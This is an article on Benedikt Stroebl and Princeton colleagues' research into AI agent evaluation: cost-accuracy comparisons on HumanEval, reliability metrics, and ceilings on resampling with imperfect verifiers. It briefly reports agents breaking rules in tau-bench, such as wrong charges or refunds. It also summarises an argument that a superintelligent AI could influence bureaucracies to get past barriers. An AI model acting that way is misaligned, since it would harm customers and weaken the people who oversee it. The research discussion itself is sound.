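# Benedikt Stroebl on cost-aware agent evaluation and the limits of inference scaling

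## Stroebl, his Princeton colleagues and their view of AI agents

Benedikt Stroebl (also spelled Ströbl) is an AI researcher who studies how to test AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. He did most of this work at Princeton University with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The work matters because people outside the field tend to treat a rising test score as evidence of which jobs agents can take over, and the Princeton group found several ways for a score to rise without the agent becoming more useful.

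Stroebl has a bachelor's degree from the Technical University of Munich and a master's from the Hertie School in Berlin. His web page lists a PhD place at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, with Narayanan as adviser. In summer 2025 he and Veniamin Veselovsky, whom he had met at Princeton, took a startup through the Y Combinator programme. Y Combinator's *Rid* page describes a service for selling household goods in which the owner texted a photo and AI agents listed the item, haggled with buyers and arranged the pickup. The company later turned to forecasting global macroeconomic events under a new name, and by May 2026 Y Combinator's *Chestnut Forty* page listed only Veselovsky as a founder. In June 2026 the notice for a talk in Munich, Tacto's *AI Lunch & Learn*, described Stroebl as "now joining one of the leading AI model labs as a Research Scientist". The lab's name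 does not appear to be public.

Stroebl does almost all of his research with others. ML Anthology's *Stroebl, Benedikt* page lists five papers, each with at least three co-authors. They include "AI Agents That Matter", on comparing agents at known cost, and CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. He also led a paper on the limits of repeated sampling and is a joint first author of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large set of standardised agent runs. The group draws wider conclusions in essays, which have a different set of authors. Stroebl co-wrote an important one in December 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the best-known one without him.

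### Agents, scaffolds, benchmarks and inference scaling

Suppose someone asks an AI system to book the cheapest Friday flight from Munich to New York that lands before six in the evening. A language model alone can only write text, so it could explain how to search for the flight but couldn't search for it or book it. To turn the model into an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to a flight-search tool, and ordinary software runs the search and pastes the results into the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until it makes a booking or gives up.

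The scaffold is everything around the model in that loop: the instructions, the tools, the code that carries out the model's requests, and any memory of earlier steps. In Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the group gives the example of Claude Code, the scaffold that lets Anthropic's Claude models act as coding agents. A model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a test result applies to the model and scaffold together.

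A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One for flight booking might have fifty requests, a mock airline database, and a rule that gives a point if the right booking is in the database at the end. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a similar benchmark, τ-bench, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers who want refunds, cancellations or changed bookings. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

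Inference scaling means using more computation when a model answers, rather than during training. The booking model could write out a long chain of reasoning about connections and time zones before it chooses, or it could repeat the whole search ten times and keep an itinerary that passes a check. A verifier does the checking, and its reliability depends a lot on the question. A program can easily confirm that a flight lands before six, but confirming that it is the cheapest one on sale takes another search, which may also miss something.

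### Four claims that evidence could contradict

Nobody in the group denies that agents are getting better. Their view is about what the improvement consists of and how soon it matters, and it comes down to roughly this:

1. An agent can have a high benchmark score and still behave unreliably, cost too much, or owe its success to a shortcut. This would be wrong if scores and rankings stayed about the same once someone counted the cost and read the records of the runs.
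2. Capability (what an agent can do at least some of the time) is different from reliability (whether it does it dependably), and gains in capability bring smaller gains in reliability. This would be wrong if measures of reliability rose in step with accuracy.
3. Inference scaling helps most where correct answers are easy to check, and repeated attempts stop helping when the check is imperfect. Large gains on tasks with no clear right answer would count against the first half. Weak models that caught up with strong ones through sheer repetition, despite a faulty check, would count against the second.
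4. Useful deployment comes well after capability. This would be wrong if economic effects regularly followed new capabilities within months.

Stroebl is a named author of a version of each claim. "AI Agents That Matter" argues the point about benchmark scores, and the other claims are in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor. The *AI hype* index of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter lists only those two as authors, but the essay's byline has all three names, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) credited all three the next day.

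### Capability and reliability

Narayanan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The app can deliver food, but hardly anyone would rely on it.

Two agents that both score 80% can behave quite differently, though. On a hundred booking requests, Agent A might always get the same eighty right and always fail on the other twenty, say those with more than one stopover, while Agent B might get any given request right four times out of five. A travel company could use Agent A right away by sending the multi-stop trips to a person, but it would need someone to check every booking Agent B made. If Agent B makes five attempts at a request, the chance that all five are right is about 33%, but the chance that at least one is right is 99.97%, so a developer who reported the best of five would make the agent look nearly perfect.

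Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, tried to measure this. (Stroebl is not an author; they thank him for comments on a draft.) They borrowed their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people:

- consistency: whether repeated runs give the same result;
- robustness: whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
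- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. Agent A scores 1 on this measure. Agent B, with p = 0.8 on every task, scores 0.36.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that need web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times. Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again, and some models did worse when the same instruction was reworded. But recent models were clearly better at matching their confidence to their success rate, and they broke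 far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as an incorrect charge or refund.

This supports treating the two properties separately, but there are reasons to doubt the flat overall trend. The formula above gives an agent that always fails a perfect consistency score of 1, and a model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time drops to 0, although most people would call that progress. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula may explain part of this. An agent also loses consistency points for reaching the right booking by a different route each time, which few travellers would mind. Most models already scored near the top on tool failures and format changes, so they had little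 room to improve. Recent models did much better on safety, but the overall score excludes it because an average would hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that the study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. It seems well supported that reliability has improved less than accuracy on these tasks, but the stronger claim that it has hardly improved depends more on how the parts of the score are combined.

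### What the December 2024 essay expected from inference scaling

The essay appeared about a month after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. The industry was now saying that making models bigger no longer brought worthwhile gains and that inference scaling would take over. Narayanan and colleagues thought it premature to declare model scaling over. They expected inference scaling to bring rapid gains in the short term, but questioned how widely those gains would spread.

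They reasoned that extra computation helps when working in steps improves the answer, as pen and paper do in mathematics. It also helps when a right answer is easier to check than to find, as in programming, which has unit tests, and mathematics, which has proof checkers. These two conditions often occur together. Extra computation is poorly suited to translation into a language with little training data, because a model cannot use reasoning to work out an idiom that was not in its data. Early results from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before it answers), fitted this fairly well. It improved a lot on mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, less on biology, and hardly at all on English.

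When the essay appeared, reasoning models did poorly inside agents. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that this was because programmers had tuned their scaffolds to older models and because the reasoning models, as far as anyone outside the labs knew, had never been trained on feedback from tools. They called both problems relatively straightforward and said that solving them might bring significant new abilities.

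Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of AI capability with a straight-line trend from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. One of the three measures consists of mathematics benchmarks and another relies heavily on software tasks, so they cannot show whether the gains extend to work that is hard to check.

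The essay's doubt about very large amounts of computation has held up less well. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen whether any real-world problem would benefit from generating millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system with 2.6 billion tokens, for $916.92. The Princeton group criticised the report in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter because Google had not released the code, the logs or the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines, and had not reported any check for copying from the many public examples. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. By the essay's criteria, software is a favourable case, so the result is consistent with its claim about easily checked problems, but whether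 any real-world problem would benefit from that many tokens is no longer an open question.

### Why deployment would lag

In the same essay, Narayanan and colleagues called the link between capability and real-world usefulness extremely weak. Companies have to turn a model into a product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. They therefore thought it might take a decade or more to build products that make full use of 2024's models.

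Narayanan and Kapoor, this time without Stroebl, built a general account on that idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They contrast this view with pictures of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized their thesis as the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when labs develop it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

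Booking agents illustrate one such limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarised the argument that a travel-booking agent has to encounter real failures to learn from them, which means waiting for the data, and that travellers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

By 2026 the group was giving more weight to one exception to its framework. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, added, "We're not AI skeptics." Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went further in November in the group's latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced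 a new research organisation, with progress towards self-improvement as the first item on its agenda, and said that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change. The group is therefore sceptical of benchmark scores and of forecasts of sudden transformation, but not of the technology itself.

### The objection from people who expect much faster progress

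The best-developed reply from the other side is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce systems so capable that today's arguments about what AI cannot do become irrelevant.

They also think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. The normal-technology essay relies on cases such as criminal risk prediction and a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases, where institutions move slowly for good reasons. AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came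 to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The two sides are partly counting different things, users and hours. The stronger part of the objection is that AI companies face little regulation, are good at using AI, and have little to stop them from using each new model to build the next. Once they have a superintelligence, it could help them get past everyone else's barriers, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

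Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself. Many of the limits on an AI system "are (and should be) external" to it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model does not by itself shorten a clinical trial. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone can overcome every obstacle, but a weaker one for the AI companies, where few external limits apply. The words "and should be" also imply that people choose to keep some of these limits, and they could drop them under competitive pressure or because an AI system persuaded them. Narayanan partly concedes this with the phrase "unless and until."

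The remaining disagreement is largely empirical and concerns whether agents can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. As evidence they cite their own 2026 test, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents. They plan to repeat the test with better models and scaffolds, which is the right thing to do because the forecast they dispute runs from 2027 to 2035, and a failure in 2026 is compatible with all of it.

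## Comparing agents at equal cost

Language models answer partly at random, so a developer can raise an agent's score just by having it call the model more often. The agent can take the most common of several answers, or keep trying until one passes a check. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for programming contests, went from solving close to 0% of problems to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if any of ten final answers was right.) Ranking agents by accuracy alone therefore favors developers who spend more on model calls.

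Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan made this complaint in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, a newsletter post from April 2024, and called for plots of accuracy against cost instead. With Zachary Siegel and Nitya Nadgir, also at Princeton, they expanded the post into a paper, published as a preprint in July 2024 and in a journal in May 2025. The journal version, *AI Agents That Matter* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), also covers shortcuts in benchmarks and published results that the group could not reproduce.

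### The HumanEval experiment

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Each describes a function, usually with a few example tests, and the model has to write the code. Hidden tests then check whether the code is right.

Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published agents that had reported top scores and shared their code. All three run their code on the example tests and differ in what they do when it fails. LDB debugs the program, LATS explores other ways of writing it, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. The group compared them with single attempts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and with three very simple agents of its own:

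- retry: call GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests;
- warming: do the same, but raise the temperature (a setting that makes the model's output more random) from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5;
- escalation: start with a small, cheap model and move up through three more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4, each time the code fails.

Each of these baselines submits one final answer per problem, so it gets only one chance at the hidden tests. The table gives averages over five runs, with costs at April 2024 prices.

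| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

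The warming baseline did as well as the best version of LDB for less than 40% of the price. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower, below a single attempt by GPT-4. As far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, nobody who had proposed a complex agent for HumanEval had compared it with baselines like these.

A benchmark's answers are more likely to appear in a newer model's training data, so the group repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agents that relied on GPT-4 lost between two and eight points, but the complex ones still did no better than the simple ones, and the cost of running LATS rose to $360.

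Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether debugging and reflection help with writing code, and that they may help on harder problems. The journal version adds that OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which came out after the preprint, beat an older model with retries and reflection added, even at equal computation. So it may matter a lot whether the reflection comes from the model's training or from the scaffold.

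Retrying also depends on how well the example tests catch wrong code. Escalation scored below GPT-4 partly because the cheap models sometimes wrote code that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones. In later work, Stroebl found that this problem limits resampling in general.

### Drawing the Pareto frontier

Agents can be compared on a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. An agent is ruled out if another is both cheaper and more accurate. This rules out LATS, because warming beats it on both measures.

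Among escalation (85.0%, $0.27), GPT-4 (89.6%, $1.93) and warming (93.2%, $2.45), each more expensive agent is also more accurate, so none is worse than another on both measures. But a developer could also mix two agents by sending each problem to warming with probability p and otherwise to escalation. On average, this mix costs 0.27 + 2.18p dollars and solves 85.0 + 8.2p per cent of the problems. As p goes from 0 to 1, its average cost and accuracy move along the straight line between the two agents.

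With p = 0.76 the mix costs $1.93, the same as GPT-4, and solves 91.2% of the problems instead of 89.6%. With p = 0.56 it matches GPT-4's accuracy for $1.49. GPT-4 is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, which consists of the agents that no other agent or mix of agents beats on both cost and accuracy. Because a developer can mix any two agents like this, the frontier is convex, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

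The same calculation rules out the $2.19 version of LDB. It is slightly cheaper than warming, but it solved 91.0%, while a mix of warming and escalation at the same price would solve about 92.2%. The $6.36 version stays on the frontier because of its extra 0.1 points, but its five runs ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so that difference is too small to be meaningful.

### Paying once to make every run cheaper

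Measuring cost also lets developers try to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and scored agents by whether they found all the right articles. They separate the fixed cost of tuning an agent once from the variable cost of running it on each question.

The group started with DSPy, a framework that tunes prompts automatically. DSPy adds up to eight worked examples to each prompt, which improves accuracy, but the developer pays for the model to process them again with every question. The group changed the tuning to look for prompts that were short as well as accurate. They used 50 questions to collect helpful examples. A search program then varied the temperature, the number and choice of examples, and whether the prompt included formatting instructions, and compared the resulting designs on another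 50 questions. The group then tested the most accurate design on 200 new questions.

With GPT-3.5, the variable cost fell by 53%, to about 17 cents per hundred questions, and accuracy stayed about the same (51%, against 47% and 50% for DSPy's two standard methods). With Llama-3-70B, the cost fell by 41%, and accuracy was 60% instead of 62%. The search cost $2.71 for GPT-3.5 and $3.84 for Llama, while DSPy's simplest method cost three cents, so the savings cover the extra tuning cost after roughly 1,300 questions. The saving looks real, but this is a single small test, and the Llama agent may have lost a point or two of accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues present it as an illustration and expect better methods to save much more.

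### Why buyers need different tests from researchers

A saving like that matters to a company that will run an agent thousands of times, but hardly at all to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works. Researchers want measurements that stay the same from year to year and don't favour a firm with cheap servers, so it makes sense for them to compare models by training computation or size. Buyers want to know the price, and other measures can mislead them. When the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart that used active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token) in place of cost. On that chart an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, although one provider charged twice as much for the Mixtral model.

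A benchmark's design can also hide costs. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and the model receives all the questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared two ways of answering them with GPT-4. One gives the model the entire novel, and the other, retrieval-augmented generation, gives it only ten short passages retrieved for each question. Both got about 68% right, but retrieval cost roughly half as much ($52.80 against $99.80).

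But readers usually ask one question at a time, so the first method has to process the whole book again for each question. A single question about a new novel costs about $1.12 that way and five cents with retrieval, a factor of 22. The gap depends on how providers charge, and it would narrow if a provider stored the processed novel and discounted later questions. NovelQA is still a reasonable test of how well a model handles long texts, which is its only stated purpose.

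### Holdout sets and shortcuts

Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer who can see the tasks can write the answers into the agent. In principle, a lookup table would score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The usual protection is a holdout set of test tasks that developers never see. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the holdout tasks should differ from the ones developers practise on. They sorted 33 benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable holdout set.

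| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of problem in a fixed form, such as grade-school mathematics | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a website that gets redesigned | Examples that differ from the practice ones | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
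| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Seventeen of the 33 benchmarks had no holdout set and no stated plan to add one. The totals in the table involve more judgement, because many developers had not said how general their benchmark was meant to be and the group had to guess. The group also gave credit for suitable holdout sets that developers had only promised.

WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab, shows how the shortcuts arise. It has no holdout set. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next one. Its developers had built in procedures for the specific kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. This design was sensible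 for the developers' purpose, which was to combine fixed procedures for tasks known in advance, but a company choosing a web agent could easily mistake the score for a measure of how well STeP works on websites in general. Kapoor and colleagues say that STeP would do drastically worse on unfamiliar sites, which seems very likely, though they did not test it.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, because they usually leave out the human user. In one study the group cites, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems.

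### Results that did not reproduce

Several published HumanEval scores were higher than any the group could reproduce. The highest reported score for LDB was 95.1%, but five new runs averaged 88.9%, and the best reached 91.5%. The reported score for LATS was 94.4%, but it averaged 88.0% in the new runs. About three points of that gap arose because the LATS team checked some answers against only part of the hidden tests.

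By contrast, the published score for plain GPT-4 was too low. The LDB paper reported 75.0%, but GPT-4 scored 89.6% when the group ran it. LDB's scaffold had seemed to add 20 points to GPT-4's score in the published figures, but in the new runs the same version of LDB scored slightly below GPT-4 alone.

These mistakes spread to a popular post by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, who wrote that GPT-3.5 scored 95.1% inside an agent loop, far above GPT-4's 67.0% on its own. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in April 2024 that GPT-4 had written the code behind the 95.1%, and GPT-3.5 had only debugged it. The 67.0% seems to come from a report on a version of GPT-4 that was a year old by then.

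The group mostly blames missing standards rather than individual teams. HumanEval's creators designed it for models, and three of its problems lack the example tests that all of these agents need. Two teams dropped those problems and a third wrote new tests, yet one leaderboard listed their scores together. Expense also makes errors harder to catch. One run of one agent on SWE-bench, a set of over 2,000 real software problems, could cost more than $8,000, so few developers repeat their runs and report how much the scores vary.

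### Is dollar cost the right measure?

One objection to comparing dollar costs is that prices change quickly. In April 2024 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $10 for the newest one, so any table of dollar costs goes out of date within months. Kapoor and colleagues reply that buyers need current prices anyway, and that evaluators should publish token counts so that anyone can recalculate the cost. They built a web page that does this for their own results. They add that when a model's price changes, the cost ratios between agents that rely on that same model hardly change. This is a good defence of the comparison between warming and LATS, but it works less well for escalation, which uses four models and depends on their relative prices.

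Comparing agents at equal cost still matters even though tokens have become cheaper. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites research showing that a given level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance requires more and more spending.

Another reader of the April post at AI as Normal Technology objected that it counted the cost of running the model but not the cost of its mistakes. On HumanEval, escalation saves $2.18 compared with warming but fails on about 13 more problems, a saving of 16 cents per extra failure. Warming is therefore the better buy for any company that loses more than 16 cents when its code is wrong. A buyer can work this out from the paper's plots, but the paper doesn't include the calculation. The journal version lists human labour and maintenance among the costs it leaves out.

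Cost also matters less when the question is whether AI can do something at all. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and that result would stand however much it cost. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should control for cost even if they only want to find good agent designs, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise accuracy. Their own experiment shows they are right about designs, but a correct proof found on the thousandth attempt still shows that AI can produce one. Cost is then useful as a second number, and the group notes, for instance, that it can help show who could afford a dangerous capability.

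The experiment's age is a more serious limitation. GPT-4 already solved all but about 17 of HumanEval's problems in one attempt, which left the complex agents almost no room to improve on it, and current models are far stronger. The ranking of these agents is now mostly of historical interest. The case for testing a new scaffold against cheap repeated attempts doesn't depend on that ranking, because models still answer partly at random.

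### Whether evaluators now report cost

In July 2024 the group wrote, in AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, that plots of cost against accuracy had become more common in the two months since its first post. Two years later, according to METR, most evaluations still reported a score at a single fixed level of spending. METR considers this practice adequate when scores level off early, but not when they keep rising with more computation, and cites *AI Agents That Matter* among the criticisms of the practice.

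Some leaderboards report cost as well as scores. The one for DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, plots scores against average cost per task, as shown in a screenshot in Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*. The Princeton group's own Holistic Agent Leaderboard also reports cost. Costs can differ widely between agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a study of six agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate set-ups cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient ones that performed comparably.

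Other researchers have combined cost and accuracy into a single number. METR describes one such measure, cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An agent that costs ten cents per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of twenty cents, the average cost of retrying until an answer is right. This figure is realistic only if the buyer can recognise the right answer.

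## Why repeated sampling reaches a ceiling

Several attempts by a cheap model can cost less than one by an expensive model, and in 2024 this raised hopes that weak models could match strong ones through repetition alone. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that weak models can't do this if whatever checks their answers sometimes accepts wrong ones. The group first posted the paper in November 2024 as "Inference Scaling fLaws", and it appeared under the new title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

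### The ceiling argument

Resampling means generating answers until one passes a verifier. An oracle verifier, such as a proof checker, never accepts a wrong answer. Unit tests are an imperfect verifier because they try a program on only a few inputs, and a wrong program may handle those inputs correctly. A wrong program that passes is a false positive, and it ends the search because the developer can't tell it from a correct one.

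Take a task that a model solves with probability r on each attempt, and a verifier that accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability r and an accepted wrong one with probability f(1 − r). Otherwise the model tries again. With unlimited attempts something eventually passes, and the probability that it is right is

r / (r + f(1 − r)).

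Extra attempts at a task make it more likely that an answer passes the verifier, but they don't change the probability that a passing answer is correct. That probability, averaged over all the tasks, is the highest accuracy that resampling can reach. If a strong model's single-sample accuracy (the share of tasks it solves with one attempt) is higher than that, the weak model cannot match it, however many attempts it gets. Stroebl and colleagues write the condition as P(correct) for the strong model > P(correct | passes the verifier) for the weak one.

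### A worked example

The paper's appendix applies a simple version of this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In this version, 58% of the tasks are easy, and the model solves them with probability 0.87 per attempt. It solves the other 42% with probability 0.13. The verifier accepts every right answer and rejects 75% of the wrong ones.

The first attempt gives a correct answer with probability 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13 = 0.559. It gives a false positive with probability 0.25 × (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87) = 0.110. In the remaining third of cases, the verifier rejects the answer and the model tries again.

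| Attempt | Chance of getting this far | Share of hard tasks | Right answer | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 0.257 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 0.152 | 0.212 |

(The last two columns apply to tasks that get as far as that attempt.)

False positives become more likely on later attempts because the mix of tasks changes, even though every attempt is independent and the model gets no worse. The verifier rejects about 10% of first attempts on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones, so most of the tasks that remain after one rejection are hard, and on those the model mostly produces wrong answers.

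If a false positive does as much harm as a right answer does good, a second attempt is worth making (0.257 against 0.186) but a third is not, even if computation is free. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, the developer shouldn't use the model at all.

With unlimited attempts, the model ends up right on 96% of the easy tasks and 37% of the hard ones, or about 72% overall. It still would not match a strong model that solves 75% in one attempt. The other 28% of tasks all end in false positives. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct answer does good, unlimited attempts are worth slightly less per task than a single one (0.43 against 0.45). Looking only at first attempts makes it easy to overestimate the ceiling, because 84% of the first answers that pass are right, but most of those come from easy tasks.

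### Experiments on HumanEval+ and MBPP+

To find out how often this happens with real models, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+. These benchmarks add many more tests to HumanEval, the programming benchmark from the group's cost experiments, and to MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. The group used the original tests as the verifier and the additional tests to identify wrong programs that had passed.

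They tested GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere Command families, and older models such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B. For most models, they sampled 200 answers per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For Command Light, which often failed to produce any passing answer, they sampled 1,000 per task on HumanEval+. They removed tasks with inconsistent or faulty tests, which left 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+.

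One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the new ones.

On both benchmarks, weaker models had a larger share of wrong answers among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was nearly linear. Several weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of passing answers were correct.

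Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program is correct if it passes all the tests, so the real ceilings could be even lower. But some of the failures are debatable. One program raised an error when it received an empty list, while the new tests required it to return an empty list, and the group acknowledges that many tasks don't specify such cases.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the group's released answers and found that wrong answers from stronger models pass the tests more often. The tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong answers and 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the original rate was the share of passing answers that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 10 of 100 answers right and 1.5% of its 90 wrong ones pass. About 12% of its passing answers are then wrong. If a strong model gets 90 right and 31% of its 10 wrong answers pass,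 only about 3% of its passing answers are wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each is harder to catch. A developer who switches to a better model therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rate again.

### How many attempts are worth making

The group then tested the effect of limiting the number of attempts, K. For each model, it shuffled the 200 HumanEval answers per task 1,000 times and took the first passing answer among the first K. A right answer earned 1 point, a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a task with no passing answer scored 0.

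When a false positive loses 4 points, the best number of attempts (K) was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With larger penalties, it could be zero. GPT-4o gained very little from extra attempts, whatever the penalty. More attempts never hurt when false positives carry no penalty, so the claim that fewer than ten attempts are often best depends on how much harm a bug does. The group has no data on that harm in real deployments. The scoring also treats a missing answer as harmless, which is reasonable if a programmer can take over but less so if the task then goes undone.

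The results varied a lot by model family. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false positives rose steeply with more attempts. For Code Llama and Command it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

False positives were also worse code stylistically. The group asked models to follow a naming style, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. For every model tested, programs that passed only the original tests broke these instructions more often than correct programs did. Part of the reason may be that hard tasks lead to both more bugs and messier programs.

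### How far the result extends

Stroebl and colleagues studied only coding tasks, with tests written by people as the verifier. Developers often have no such tests and must get a model to write them, which could add more false positives and also make the verifier reject correct answers. The group did not try repairing an answer after it passes, or prompting for more varied attempts. The result also doesn't cover the gains that reasoning models such as o1 get from their training.

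The argument applies to any subject, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests it in mathematics. It uses 512 grade-school problems with 32 answers each from a model of about a billion parameters, which gets 20.9% right in one attempt. Using a perfect verifier to pick from the 32 answers raises this to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random cuts accuracy to 53.1%, and reversing 30% cuts it to 28.7%, well below the 45.5% from taking the most common answer. The drop is steep because the model produces almost four wrong answers for every right one, so even a low error rate lets many wrong answers through. Real verifiers don't err at random, though, and their mistakes can be harder to average out.

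Stroebl and colleagues also write that their findings weaken support for their earlier claim, in "AI Agents That Matter", that resampling improves accuracy effectively. The two papers' results are compatible, since the earlier retry agents used GPT-4, a strong model, and stopped after five attempts. But the earlier paper scored answers with HumanEval's original tests, so it probably counted some wrong programs from both simple and complex agents as right.

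### Can a better verifier raise the ceiling?

Unit tests only pass or fail an answer. If a verifier gives scores instead, for example because it is another model rating answers from 0 to 10, the developer can raise the pass mark. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how much this helps. As the pass mark rises, accuracy on a question approaches

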